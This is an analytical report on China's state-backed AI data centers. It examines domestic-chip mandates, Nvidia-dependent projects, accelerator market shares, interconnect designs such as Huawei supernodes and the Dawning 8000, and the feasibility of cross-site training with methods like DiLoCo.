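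The strictest known rule dates from autumn 2025. Reuters, citing two people who knew of the guidance, reported that the government had required new data centers that had received state funds to use only domestic AI chips (carried by Free Malaysia Today, 5 November 2025). Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel their orders. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

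The wording "any state funds" could affect many private companies, because most Chinese data centers have received some public money. One of the projects that stopped was in a northwestern province, where a private technology company with state funding had planned to use Nvidia chips. The guidance would also keep out the H20 and limit the use of gray-market H200s and B200s, according to TechInformed. But the ban applied to new and unfinished projects, so centers already running could presumably keep their Nvidia chips.

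The ban's reach is still unclear. The two sources did not name the agency behind the order and did not know whether it applied nationwide or only in some provinces. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the ban as in force with no end date, but it was last updated on the day of the first reports, so it doesn't cover any later changes.

Later events suggest that the policy remained in place or became stricter. The Trump administration began to license some H200 exports in January 2026. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press article, reports that by the time Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had won permission to sell the chip, Beijing had switched to encouraging domestic ones. In April, Trivium China (2026), a policy research firm, called the refusal to let in H200s a huge mistake because Chinese AI companies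 did not have enough chips to serve their customers. Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang gave a speech on self-reliance in AI the same month. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a draft national plan from June would require 80 percent domestic technology.

The main drawback of these rules for state-backed centers may be that chips are harder to get. American sanctions limit the equipment that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can buy, which holds back production of advanced accelerators. ByteDance and Alibaba have also ordered Ascend 950PRs, according to BestHub. A city that is allowed to buy only Chinese chips therefore competes for them with much richer companies, some of which can still get Nvidia chips.

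### Nvidia projects on paper and in operation

In November 2026 Reuters published evidence that many Chinese projects still depended on Nvidia. It examined more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures, and found projects and equipment deals worth over 23 billion yuan (more than $3 billion) based on restricted chips such as the H100, H200 and H800. The buyers included local government-backed ventures, universities and regional computing centers, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026).

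Reuters did not say how many of the projects were state-backed or what share of the money they accounted for. The article shows that at least one was, but even a rough percentage would be a guess. The percentage would also depend on the definition of "state-backed", since a private data center with a small city grant might fall under the November 2025 ban and still not count as state-backed in this report.

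The 23 billion yuan includes planned investments and signed contracts as well as finished installations, and it covers buildings and power systems in addition to chips. Reuters found that some facilities were already running restricted processors, but for others the records show only plans. For example, one facility in the northwestern province of Gansu expected to install thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, but it is unclear whether they arrived.

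Northwestern Polytechnical paid about 437,000 yuan per H200. At that price, the whole 23 billion yuan would have bought about 53,000 H200s, with a combined peak of about 52 EFLOPS, or less than 3 percent of China's intelligent computing total in June 2026. This is a rough upper limit. A large buyer might get a better price, but the real number is almost certainly much lower because so much of the money goes to other things. The chips would also be spread over many sites. Still, 29,000 H200s would be enough for the 100-day run, so one large project could matter if someone built it.

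The projects are hard to reconcile with a complete ban. Some may have been more than 30 percent finished when the guidance came out. Others may have no state funding or be in provinces that never applied it, and a few may be breaking the rule. AsiaOne presented Huang's resignation on 12 November as a new danger to all of them, because he had lobbied for looser export controls. That danger has lessened, since Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

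An earlier Bloomberg investigation, published in July 2025, reported that Chinese companies were aiming to put more than 115,000 Nvidia chips into data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai, two thinly populated western regions outside the eight hubs (Fortune, 2025). If all the chips were H100s, their combined peak would be about 114 EFLOPS, more than 16 times Harbin's.

These plans are even weaker evidence of state-backed capacity than the Reuters review. The figure covers companies without separating state-owned from private ones, and a local government may have approved a project without funding it. The figure also includes chips that the companies hoped to get despite export controls. The ban on foreign chips came a few months later and would have applied to unfinished projects with state funding. The 115,000 chips are therefore best treated as a measure of demand in mid-2025 and should not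 be included in counts of installed accelerators.

### Market shares and why they mislead

IDC counts the accelerators that suppliers ship to China each year.

| Period | All accelerators | Nvidia | Chinese makers | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | over 2.7 million | – | over 820,000 (30%) | – |
| 2025 | about 4 million | about 2.2 million (55%) | 1.65 million (41%) | about 812,000 |
| First half of 2026 | about 2 million | 678,000 (34%) | 47–66% | 572,000 (28%) |

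The 2025 figures come from Khaleej Times. The 2026 shares come from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), and the total for that half-year comes from *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) on AdValorem, an investor's website. After Huawei, the largest Chinese suppliers were T-Head with 7 percent, Cambricon with 5, Kunlunxin with 4 and Hygon with 3. Together with Huawei they had 47 percent, and the remaining 19 percent went to smaller Chinese makers and the American company AMD. AMD had only 4 percent in 2025, so the Chinese share in early 2026 was probably around 60 percent. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) also put the Chinese share above half in July.

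Other figures for Nvidia's share are much lower. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reports that Bernstein Research expected it to drop to 8 percent in 2026. Huang has said that it is zero, though he may be counting only the advanced chips that Nvidia can sell directly. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC does not say which products make up the 34 percent or whether they include the B200 and B300.

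These shares are all poor estimates of the mix in state-backed centers, mainly because private companies buy so many of the chips. In October 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had more than 3 million of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 cards on order, according to *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* (2026). That is 1.5 times the number of accelerators shipped to China in the first half of the year. Nvidia could not promise to deliver the cards, but delivering even a third of them would raise its market share without adding any to state-backed centers. The domestic share of new purchases by state-backed centers is therefore probably well above 60 percent.

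Private demand is also moving toward Chinese chips. Fortune (2026) describes a survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies, many of whom were evaluating accelerators from Hygon and Cambricon. If these companies switch, domestic chips will gain market share even if the state centers' equipment stays the same.

Shipments also differ from what is installed. Chinese makers now sell more accelerators than foreign makers, but from the start of 2024 to mid-2026 they shipped roughly 3.6 million, against about 4.9 million from foreign makers. Centers that opened before 2024 have still older equipment. IDC's shares also count every accelerator equally, although a B200 has about 15 times the peak rate of a Tiangai 100. Counted by units, Shandong's 1,024 cards would equal 1,024 H100s, which have more than six times the peak rate.

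## How are the chips connected inside a center?

A typical local center from 2023 or 2024 consists of servers with eight accelerators each. Very fast links connect the chips inside a server, and a network that is often around ten times slower connects the servers. Since 2025, some state-backed centers have also installed supernodes, which extend the fast links to hundreds of chips. This makes it easier to train large models, because the chips in a training run exchange data many times a second.

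### What the chips send each other

In a common training setup, each parameter takes up 18 bytes of memory, according to *AsyncHZP* (Bai, Huang et al., 2025), a paper from ByteDance. The parameter takes two bytes and its gradient, which indicates how to adjust it, takes four. The other twelve hold a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs 18 terabytes, or the memory of about 280 Ascend 910B chips, not counting intermediate results. Engineers split the work among chips in four main ways and usually combine several of them.

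Tensor parallelism splits each large matrix multiplication among a group of chips. Each chip computes only part of the answer, so the chips must exchange and combine their parts before the next operation can start. Bai and colleagues count eight such exchanges per layer, and a large model has dozens of layers.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a block of consecutive layers. Each group passes its results to the next, and gradients later travel back along the same path. The groups exchange little data, but the last groups sit idle at first, and the first groups have to wait at the end. With eight groups and 32 small batches of text, the simplest schedule leaves each chip idle for 7/39 of the time, or about 18 percent.

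In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and work on different text. They average their gradients once per training step, so the copies stay identical. A variant called ZeRO saves memory by dividing the stored values among the copies, but the chips must then fetch parameters much more often. Bai and colleagues argue that this becomes inefficient in very large groups, and their method can keep those exchanges inside one server.

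The table gives a rough calculation for a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. The calculation assumes each copy of the model runs on 64 chips, with eight-way tensor parallelism and eight pipeline groups, and that a step has 32 small batches of 8,192 tokens. The two speeds are for a link inside a Huawei supernode and for an ordinary 200-gigabit network port.

| Method | How often chips exchange data | Sent per chip and step | Time at 392 GB/s | Time at 25 GB/s |
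|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 8 times per layer and small batch | 300 GB | 0.8 s | 12 s |
| Data | once per step | 9 GB | 0.02 s | 0.35 s |
| Pipeline | twice per small batch | 1 GB | under 0.01 s | 0.04 s |

The calculations would take about 4.4 seconds on chips as fast as the Ascend 910C running at half their peak rate. Communication for tensor parallelism over the ordinary network would therefore take almost three times as long as the calculations, while the other two methods would hardly slow the work down.

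Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many specialized blocks called experts. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts per layer and sends each token to eight of them. If the experts are on different chips, the token's data must travel to all eight and back in every such layer, and training repeats the trip in reverse. For a model of this shape, this adds up to as much as 27 megabytes per token. A 200-gigabit port would take about a millisecond to send that much data, roughly twice as long as a 910C would take to do the token's calculations.

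Many operators therefore keep tensor and expert parallelism inside one server and use the slower network for the other two, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on Huawei's first large supernode. But good software can make it practical to spread experts across servers. DeepSeek runs its models with experts spread over as many as 144 Nvidia H800s in 18 servers, according to the same paper. The chips work on one batch while they send the data for another, which hides much of the communication delay.

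### InfiniBand and RoCE

The fast links inside a server are usually the chipmaker's own, such as Nvidia's NVLink or Huawei's Unified Bus. Between servers, most AI clusters use remote direct memory access, in which a network card writes into another machine's memory without going through that machine's main processor.

InfiniBand is a type of network designed for large computing clusters. Its switches send data only when the receiver has room for it, so very little is lost. Nvidia is the main supplier, which is a problem for a center that must buy Chinese equipment. The alternative, RoCE, provides remote memory access over Ethernet, and many companies make the switches. Ordinary Ethernet drops data when it is congested, and one late message can hold up thousands of chips, so RoCE needs careful tuning. It can still support very large training runs, such as Meta's for the largest Llama 3 model.

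### What a typical local center has

There seems to be no public survey of how local centers were wired in 2023 and 2024, but most descriptions are of servers with eight accelerators each. A manager at Moore Threads called this the earlier norm in an interview for *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (Yang, 2026). China Mobile's pool in Shandong, with 1,024 Iluvatar cards, would have 128 such servers. CAICT reports that RoCE switches from ZTE connect them.

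Beijing's draft construction standard for AI computing centers, which CAICT and the Beijing branches of the three state telecom operators helped to write, describes the rest of such a center. It applies to new centers, so an older one may well fall short of it. The draft separates the traffic between accelerators from storage, customer services and management, so that a big file transfer does not disturb a training job. It recommends these port speeds:

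| Network | Recommended port speed, gigabits per second |
|---|---|
| Between accelerators | 200 or more |
| Storage | 25 or more |
| Customer services | 10 or more |
| Management | 1 to 10 or more |

The draft allows at most three layers of switches. It also recommends connecting the first network card of every server to one switch, the second to another, and so on. This suits the usual division of work, because in data parallelism each chip mostly exchanges gradients with the chips in the same position in other servers. Centers with domestic equipment must support RoCE, while others may use InfiniBand.

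For storage, the draft calls for a mix of all-flash servers and cheaper ones that combine flash with ordinary disks. The system must be able to save a training job and restart it after a failure. By the byte counts above, one saved copy of a trillion-parameter model is about 14 terabytes. Even storage that writes 100 gigabytes per second would take more than two minutes to save it.

A small center rarely needs all this networking between servers. Fully fine-tuning a model with ten billion parameters takes about 180 gigabytes of memory, plus space for intermediate results, and a server with eight 910Bs has 512 gigabytes. The whole job can run inside one server, using the fast links between its chips.

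### Several makes of chip in one center

Each chipmaker has its own software for exchanging data between chips. Huawei's HCCL and Nvidia's NCCL cannot exchange data directly, so a training job that uses both companies' chips needs an extra layer of software, which often routes the data through the servers' main memory.

Differences in speed also waste capacity. Suppose a center has 500 Ascend 910Bs at 400 TFLOPS each and 500 Tiangai 100s at 147 TFLOPS each. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the Ascends wait for the Tiangais, and all 1,000 chips together reach only 147 PFLOPS, less than the 200 PFLOPS the Ascends would reach alone. Engineers can give the slower chips less work, but they have to divide the work again for each new model.

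The simplest approach is usually to put each make of chip in its own pool and send each job to a suitable pool. Beijing's draft recommends that a center be able to schedule work on at least two makes. Separate pools work well for inference and small training jobs, because each job fits in one pool. For a large training run, a center with 1,000 chips from each of three makers is closer to a 1,000-chip center than a 3,000-chip one.

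### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's paper describes a supernode with 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 CPUs spread across 48 servers. Each server has eight Ascend chips, four CPUs and seven small switches. Twelve racks hold the servers, and four more hold a second layer of switches.

This second layer has seven separate groups of 16 switches, one group for each of the seven switches in a server. Every switch in a server has a link to all 16 switches in its group, and each of those 16 has 48 ports, one for every server. All 384 chips can therefore send data to one another at the same time, each at its full speed of 392 gigabytes per second. Sending data between servers instead of within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3 percent and adds less than a microsecond of delay.

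CAICT puts the gain in bandwidth between servers at 15 times, which is about right compared with a 200-gigabit port. Tensor and expert parallelism are no longer limited to eight chips. In Huawei's tests with DeepSeek-R1, 160 accelerators worked as one group, with a single expert on each of their 320 processor dies. These tests ran inference, so they provide little evidence of how well the machine trains a model over several months.

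Supernodes still need an ordinary network to connect to each other. Each chip has a separate RoCE connection for this, at about 50 gigabytes per second. A 100-day training run of 10^26 operations would take about 37,000 of these chips, or 97 supernodes, and data and pipeline parallelism would have to work across that slower network.

### The Atlas 950 and the Dawning 8000

Huawei first exhibited a real Atlas 950 SuperPoD at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. It had 1,024 chips and a peak of 1 EFLOPS in the 8-bit FP8 format, according to Yang. That is one eighth of the 8,192 chips in Huawei's original 2025 design.

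*Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (Jin, 2026) describes the system as several times faster than Nvidia's NVL144. This probably holds only for the full design, since Nvidia specifies about 1.2 EFLOPS in FP8 for a single NVL144 rack. The 256 terabytes in the title work out to about 250 gigabytes per chip, more than twice what a 950PR has, so the figure probably includes the ordinary processors' memory.

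Sugon's Dawning 8000 contains 1,600 kilometers of cable and weighs around 1,500 tons, according to Alwihda Info's *China Activates Its First Fully Domestic 100,000-Card AI Supercluster* (2026), a reprinted People's Daily article. Chen (2026), in *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了*, confirms that it uses Hygon chips. Sugon's own InfiniBand-like network, scaleFabric, connects them, so the 100,000 cards form a very large cluster rather than one giant supernode.

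Evidence on how well the whole machine works together is still mixed. At the launch in July, more than 70 applications had run on around 10,000 cards. By October, more than 20 applications had run on the full system, according to Wang and Ma (2026), in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*. The reported examples are mostly scientific simulations, such as those of turbulence and the movement of a trillion atoms of water. Many simulations send data mainly between neighboring parts of the problem, so good results on them don't guarantee good results for a language model.

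Alwihda Info also reports full utilization in the first week, with an average of 150,000 jobs a day. That is one or two jobs per card per day, which suggests most were small.

### How they compare with Nvidia's racks

The Nvidia link speeds below come from Nvidia's specifications, and the Atlas 950's comes from Huawei's 2025 announcement. The power figures for whole systems are approximate outside estimates. A dash means there is no reliable figure.

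| System | Accelerators | Link speed per accelerator, GB/s in one direction | Power, kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 900 | 140 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin, formerly NVL144 | 72, with two dies each | 1,800 | around 200 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 392 | 560 |
| Huawei Atlas 950, as exhibited | 1,024 | about 1,000 | – |
| Sugon Dawning 8000 | about 100,000 | – | – |

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. A CloudMatrix 384 has a peak of about 300 PFLOPS in FP16, compared with about 180 for a GB300 rack, and its links carry more than twice as much data in total. But it uses four times the power, or about 2.4 times as much per PFLOPS. It also has more than five times as many accelerators, any of which can fail.

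One broken card can halt a supernode worth more than 100 million yuan, the Moore Threads manager told Yang, whereas in an eight-card server it affects only a small part of a center. Operators can reduce this risk with spare chips and software that moves the work elsewhere. Lenovo, which sells supernodes, says they are over 30 percent more efficient than traditional servers, according to China Daily, but the figure comes without details of the workload.

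### Which ones are installed?

China Telecom had an Ascend supernode cluster running at its Shaoguan site by November 2025, according to CAICT. This is the clearest case of a Huawei supernode in a state-backed center, although the number of chips is unknown. There are probably others. Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes of the 910C generation (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). If each has 384 chips, that is more than 384,000 chips, but private companies surely own many of them.

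The Dawning 8000 has been in use since 10 July 2026, according to *我国全国产十万卡AI超集群落成* (Mao and Liang, 2026). It is in Zhengzhou, at the core site of the national supercomputing internet, a state-led platform that gives researchers and companies access to many machines. It is therefore very likely state-backed, though the launch reports don't name its legal owner. Sugon has begun developing a second system of the same size with a research institute in Beijing.

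| System | Place or buyer | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend supernode cluster | China Telecom, Shaoguan | running by November 2025 |
| Dawning 8000 | Zhengzhou | running since July 2026 |
| 3,840 Ascend supernode chips | China Mobile, Hohhot and possibly other sites | bid results published in August 2026 |
| 20,480 supernode chips | China Mobile | winning bidders selected by early November 2026 |
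| 52,160 supernode chips | China Mobile | tender issued in November 2026 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | no state-backed site named | exhibited in July 2026 |
| Ascend 960 supernode, 4,096 chips | none | announced in September 2026, chips due in 2027 |

Huawei also said in September that supernodes with Ascend 950 chips had entered commercial use, but TechNode doesn't name the customers or give the size of the machines.

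China Mobile's orders are larger than anything it is known to have installed. *中国移动人工智能超节点设备集采，规模为3840卡* (Jiujiu, 2026) describes a July tender for the Hohhot expansion and a supplementary purchase. *33.5亿元！中国移动再次加码华为昇腾* (Kuaikeji, 2026) gives the size as 480 servers, exactly enough for ten CloudMatrix 384s, so the company was probably buying those. Together with an earlier round, the purchases came to more than 10,000 chips.

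The next order included 20,480 chips, 448 RoCE switches and 82 sets of storage equipment, according to Zhidongxi's *116亿元国产算力大单！大华股份拿下26.3亿* (2026). Five suppliers split the order in multiples of 1,024 chips, so China Mobile may be getting 20 supernodes of the size Huawei exhibited in Shanghai. Eastmoney's *超节点招标密集落地 两大运营商超550亿元算力集采来袭* (2026) reports the further tender for 52,160 chips.

These two orders total 72,640 chips. Even with the slower 950PR, the 100-day run would need 58,000 chips, so the orders would be enough, but only if China Mobile put most of them in one cluster. It could just as well divide them among a dozen regional centers.

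### Can an older center be upgraded?

The network between servers is the easiest part to improve, because an operator can install faster switches and network cards without replacing the accelerators. But the fast links are built into the servers and chips, so a center can't turn its old eight-card servers into a supernode. It has to buy new machines, though it can keep the old ones for inference or small training jobs.

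Existing buildings may not be able to supply enough power for supernodes. The Moore Threads manager in Yang's article says an ordinary Chinese rack had about 6 kilowatts of power two or three years ago, while a dense supernode rack can need 48. Even one server with eight H100s can draw around 10 kilowatts. Some centers built for AI in 2023 had more power per rack, but still much less than a dense supernode rack can need.

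A hall with 1,000 old racks has about 6 megawatts for its equipment. In total, that is enough for ten CloudMatrix 384s, which need about 5.6 megawatts and take up only 160 racks. But the hall's cables deliver too little power to each rack, and its air conditioning can't remove that much heat from such a small area. The floor also has to support the weight of the new racks.

Beijing's draft recommends liquid cooling for racks above 20 kilowatts. In the most common method, a liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to equipment outside the hall. To switch, an older center needs new pipes, pumps and heat exchangers, and it usually keeps some fans to cool the other parts. At a China Mobile center in Suzhou, liquid cooling cut the energy used to remove heat by 50 to 60 percent, according to CAICT.

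Many centers could probably convert one room at a time. The Dawning 8000's cooling would be much harder to retrofit because it immerses the electronics in a liquid that removes heat by boiling, and it supports cabinets of up to a megawatt.

Supplying a new center with electricity can take much longer than constructing the building. China Mobile's recent expansion in Hohhot took 211 days with factory-made modules, according to China Daily's *Modular builds back AI infrastructure* (2026). Sean (2026), in *China Mobile AI Cards*, cites industry sources who say a data hall takes four to five months to build, while its substation takes about 18 months to get approved. For an owner who needs capacity soon, an old center's grid connection may therefore be worth more than its chips.

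## Can separate centers be joined for one training run?

If a center lacks the space or power for a larger cluster, its owner might try to join it with another center. Two or three large centers can probably share one training run if they have similar chips and fast fiber between them. China's state telecom companies have tested this with about a thousand accelerators. But the national computing network mostly sends each whole job to a single center with room for it, which is easier but doesn't allow a training run larger than the biggest single cluster can handle.

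### Sending whole jobs

An animation studio in the Greater Bay Area sends its rendering to data centers in Gui'an, in the southwest, according to People's Daily. The servers there do all the rendering, so the long-distance link carries only instructions and finished pictures. A company can send a training job to a remote center in the same way. Xinhua describes a data center near Chengdu where staff match a technology company's urgent training request with available accelerators. The center's platform lists about 10 EFLOPS of computing power.

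The national supercomputing internet, whose core site is in Zhengzhou, has connected more than 30 centers with 200,000 GPUs, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the software breaks it into jobs, finds suitable machines and queues the jobs. xAI reported about as many accelerators in its Colossus cluster, but those are in one city and can work together on one model.

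City platforms also match customers with machines. According to CAICT, Shanghai's platform lets customers trade idle capacity across cities, owners and makes of chip, and it includes centers in Changsha and Karamay. If all 18 EFLOPS on the platform could work together at an MFU of 40 percent, they would finish 10^26 operations in about 160 days. But Karamay is more than 3,000 kilometers from Shanghai, and many of the other machines belong to competing companies.

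Wuxi's platform had served 17 companies by late 2025, with deals worth about 24 million yuan. That would buy about 55 H200s at the price Northwestern Polytechnical University paid.

Two national platforms are meant to connect the separate centers. The China Computing Platform, which MIIT supervises, had connected to 10 provincial-level platforms by August 2025 and to all 31 by September 2026, according to Xinhua. Its online shop has more than 200 suppliers and 10,000 business customers. Its main achievement so far is monitoring, and putting nationwide scheduling into practice is listed as a next step.

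The National Data Administration has a separate platform for monitoring and scheduling, which it still describes as a test and verification platform. More than 20 organizations that schedule computing joined it in August 2026, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). In June 2026, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said the technology and rules for scheduling still needed breakthroughs.

### Why anyone would split a run

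*AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (2025), a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, defines cross-region training as combining several centers to train one model. The usual argument for this is that models with trillions of parameters may need 10,000 or 100,000 accelerators, and one site may not have enough power or space for them. CAICT adds that joining centers could put idle accelerators to use.

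American companies have already trained frontier models across several data centers. Google did so with its first Gemini Ultra model in 2023, and OpenAI later did the same with GPT-4.5. Both companies had far more control over their chips and networks than a customer who rents capacity from several Chinese cities.

### How much data the sites must exchange

Splitting a run between sites usually means data parallelism, which requires the sites to exchange gradients after every step. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the gradients total 140 GB at 16 bits each. Sending them takes 1.4 seconds over an 800 Gbps link and 112 seconds over a 10 Gbps link.

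Whether that is slow depends on how long the calculations take. Training needs about six operations per parameter for each token. At an MFU of 40 percent, two centers of Wuhan's size, with 400 PFLOPS each, would together take 5.25 seconds to do the model's calculations for a step of four million tokens. One center alone would take 10.5 seconds.

| Setup | Average time per step | Speed compared with one center |
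|---|---|---|
| One center | 10.5 s | 1 |
| Two centers, 800 Gb/s | 6.7 s | 1.6 |
| Two centers, 10 Gb/s | 117 s | 0.09 |
| Two centers, 10 Gb/s, exchanging data every 500 steps | 5.5 s | 1.9 |

The table leaves out network delay and compression, and it assumes the chips stop calculating during each exchange. In practice, they can start sending some gradients while they calculate the rest. This overlap could hide most of the 1.4-second exchange, but no more than five seconds of the 112-second one, because the calculation takes only five seconds.

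A larger model needs a faster link. The gradients of a model with a trillion parameters take up two terabytes, which would take 20 seconds to send at 800 gigabits per second. A telecom company can send many such signals through one fiber by using different colors of light, which could cut the time to a second or two. But a customer would have to reserve all that capacity for months.

The training text is tiny by comparison. Four million tokens take up about 16 megabytes, so a center can easily read its data from far away. CAICT gives this as another reason to connect centers, because a customer can keep sensitive records in its own region and rent accelerators elsewhere.

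### What 20 milliseconds allows

Li said that by the end of 2025, 145 trunk cables served the hubs, and the network delay was below 20 milliseconds between any two hubs and between every province and the hubs. A delay this short is fine for sending whole jobs and does little harm when sites exchange gradients once per step.

Splitting each layer of the model between sites would make a training run impractically slow. In the previous section's 80-layer example, each chip takes part in 2,560 exchanges per step for tensor parallelism. If each exchange took 20 milliseconds, the chips would wait about 51 seconds for every 4.4 seconds of calculation. Each site therefore has to keep these exchanges inside its own buildings.

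The latency target also doesn't cover how much data a link can carry, but bandwidth is improving too. CCTV reports that a new cable along a high-speed railway through the Qinling mountains has 16 times the capacity of the previous generation.

Distance also makes it harder to avoid losing data. When an RoCE switch is too full, it signals the sender to pause. Over 300 kilometers, that signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to arrive, and data already in transit keeps reaching the switch for another 1.5 milliseconds. At 800 gigabits per second, about 300 megabytes can arrive in those three milliseconds, more than many ordinary data-center switches can store. Long-distance training therefore needs special switches or better flow control.

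### Synchronizing less often

DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, avoids most of the traffic between sites. Each site starts with the same model and trains it alone for, say, 500 steps. The sites then average their changes to each parameter, and a second optimizer uses this average, along with earlier ones, to update the shared model. Every site then starts again from the new version.

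The sites still exchange 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, but only once every 500 steps. Even on the slow link, where the exchange takes 112 seconds, this adds only 0.22 seconds to the average step. A successor, Streaming DiLoCo, sends different parts of the model at different times while training continues. It also uses four bits per number, which reduces the 140 GB to 35 GB.

However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from each token. In the original experiments, eight copies did about as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication, but the models had at most 400 million parameters. Charles and colleagues at Google later tested the method on models of up to ten billion parameters and found that it worked relatively better as models grew. That is encouraging, but a trillion-parameter model would be 100 times larger than the largest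 they tested.

The largest public runs are also small by frontier standards. In 2024 the American startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-parameter model, on one trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s at a time across three continents. The largest public run by 2026 seems to be Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens with a related method. It took roughly 5 × 10^23 operations, about half a percent of the 10^26 yardstick. Large companies may have done larger runs privately.

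Memory would also limit China's small centers. The simplest version of DiLoCo requires every site to hold a full copy of the model and its training values. For a trillion-parameter model, that takes about 280 Ascend 910Bs, but a 100-PFLOPS center would have only about 250. Better software can't add computing capacity, so Wuxi's 20 centers would still need more than two years to perform 10^26 operations.

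### The Chinese trials

All three state telecom companies have tested training across sites. The percentages below compare the speed of the joined sites with that of a single cluster, and a dash means there is no reliable figure.

| Company | Distance | Model parameters | Accelerators | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Unicom | 300 km | – | – | over 95% |
| China Mobile | – | 70 billion | – | over 98% |
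| China Telecom | 120 km | 175 billion | 1,024 | over 95% |
| China Telecom | 500 km | 177 billion | 1,024 | – |

China Unicom ran its trial from its Lingang center in Shanghai. According to CAICT, the network inside the sites had more than 16 times the bandwidth of the connection between them, which suggests that a fairly low-bandwidth link can be enough for joint training. But CAICT gives neither the size of the model nor the number of chips, and a large model on few chips is an easy test, because the calculations take long enough for the sites to exchange data in the meantime.

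China Mobile worked with the equipment makers H3C and Lumentum at its Luquan center in Hebei, near Beijing. They used 800-gigabit Ethernet, which cut the cost per bit by 40 percent and power use by 35 percent, according to CAICT. The sites may have been fairly close together, since 环球网's *中国移动发布原创智算互联技术及全球首台百T级智算互联设备样机* describes a trial, apparently the same one, between centers in a single group of cities. The article also mentions that the company was developing an 800-gigabit standard for distances of 20 kilometers.

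In March 2026 China Mobile showed a prototype router for longer links. It can carry 115.2 terabits per second, equal to 144 links of 800 gigabits per second each. The company said, in what is a product claim, that the router would keep efficiency above 98 percent over more than 100 kilometers. The prototype is still some way from a network that customers can rent.

China Telecom's trials are easier to judge because the number of accelerators is known. Over 120 kilometers of fiber, data parallelism and pipeline parallelism each reached more than 95 percent of the speed of a single cluster, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster*. The company extended the distance to 500 kilometers in what Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* calls a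 pilot commercial deployment. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*, a journal paper by researchers from China Telecom and Huawei, also covers such links.

These are good engineering results, but 1,024 accelerators are not many. If they were as fast as A100s, they would take about 25 years to perform 10^26 operations. A frontier run would need tens of thousands of accelerators, and at that size each site would have frequent failures, any of which could stop the other sites too.

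The four trials probably didn't produce finished models either. Training a 175-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, would take 1,024 A100s about four weeks, while a speed comparison takes only hours. The sites very likely had identical chips, since combining different makes of chip would have been worth announcing.

The government still treats splitting a training run across centers as something to develop. A November 2026 plan for a new-generation communications network, from MIIT and two other agencies, calls for one national platform to monitor and schedule computing. It also promotes lossless long-distance transmission and direct access to memory in distant machines, which training across sites needs.

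### Different chips at different sites

Centers in different cities often have chips from different makers, which causes the same problems as mixing chips inside one building. Research suggests that software can solve much of this, at least at moderate scale. HetHub, a training system described in 2024, was tested with a 140-billion-parameter model on 128 AMD accelerators and 640 from another maker, and reached 97 percent of the maximum speed its developers considered theoretically possible. In 2025, a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested its H2 system with a 100-billion-parameter model on more than 1,000 chips of several types. H2 beat the team's single-type baseline by up to 16 percent, probably in part because each type of chip got the work that suited it.

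Both systems divide one copy of the model among the chips, so the chips have to exchange data constantly. DiLoCo might suit mixed sites better, because each site could train its own copy with its chipmaker's software and exchange only parameter changes, which are ordinary numbers that any chip can read. A slower site could do fewer steps before each exchange. In the earlier example of 500 Ascend 910Bs and 500 Tiangai 100s, this could raise the total from 147 PFLOPS to as much as 270.

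It is unclear how well this would work in a very large run. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and unequal sites would contribute updates of unequal quality to the shared model. A developer with enough money would probably prefer to buy identical chips.

### The two-trillion-yuan plan

In June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years and to connect the country's scattered centers into one network by 2028. China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centers, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds, supplemented by bank loans and private capital. The 2 trillion yuan did not include what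 Alibaba, Tencent and other private companies spend themselves.

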